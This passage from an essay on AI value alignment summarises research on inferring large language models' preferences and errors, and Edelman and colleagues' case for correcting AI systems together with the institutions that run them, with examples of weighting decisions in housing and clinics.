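An AI system's careless choices can hide unequal weights, just as a human institution's can. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a model's preferences and its errors together, including a chance that it picks at random. It uses fifteen choice tests to check the preferences it infers from models' behaviour in strategic games. Consistency is not enough either, because a system could consistently count one group a hundred times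 as much as another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' estimates of a person's tastes in flights, flats and hotel rooms fit a single set of dollar values, and notes that passing would not prove the values accurate.

### When the institution needs correcting

A system can pass all of these checks and still serve a bad purpose. Edelman and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the organisations that run it is not enough if those organisations' goals conflict with what people value. They trace how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, a count of daily users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market. They call for correcting AI systems and institutions together.

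Edelman and colleagues raise a serious objection to learning only from past choices. Preferences recovered from a society before and after it abolished slavery would differ, but nothing in the data would show that the change was progress. The researchers want systems to store values along with the reasons for them, in what they call thick models of value. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical. Someone would also have to decide which reasons count.

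Developers could already do a modest version of this by recording next to each weight who chose it, why, and what would make it lapse. If a housing office counts families from one district 1.6 times as much because they have waited longer, the extra weight should end when the waiting times are equal. Without a record of that reason, the weight would stay at 1.6 until somebody remembered to question it.

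The same concern applies to the body that decides referred cases. If a clinic's prejudice produced the range, sending the close cases back to the clinic will not help, so the body needs members from outside the clinic, including some of the people the clinic ranks last.

A body with a backlog may also want to train a model on its past rulings and let it decide the waiting cases. Edelman and colleagues object to a similar proposal, in which AI representatives would use citizens' earlier preferences to guess what they want. They argue that such representatives lack accountability and that the method assumes people's preferences stay the same. A model that predicted the body's rulings would have both faults, and the close cases would again depend on past decisions that nobody had reconsidered.
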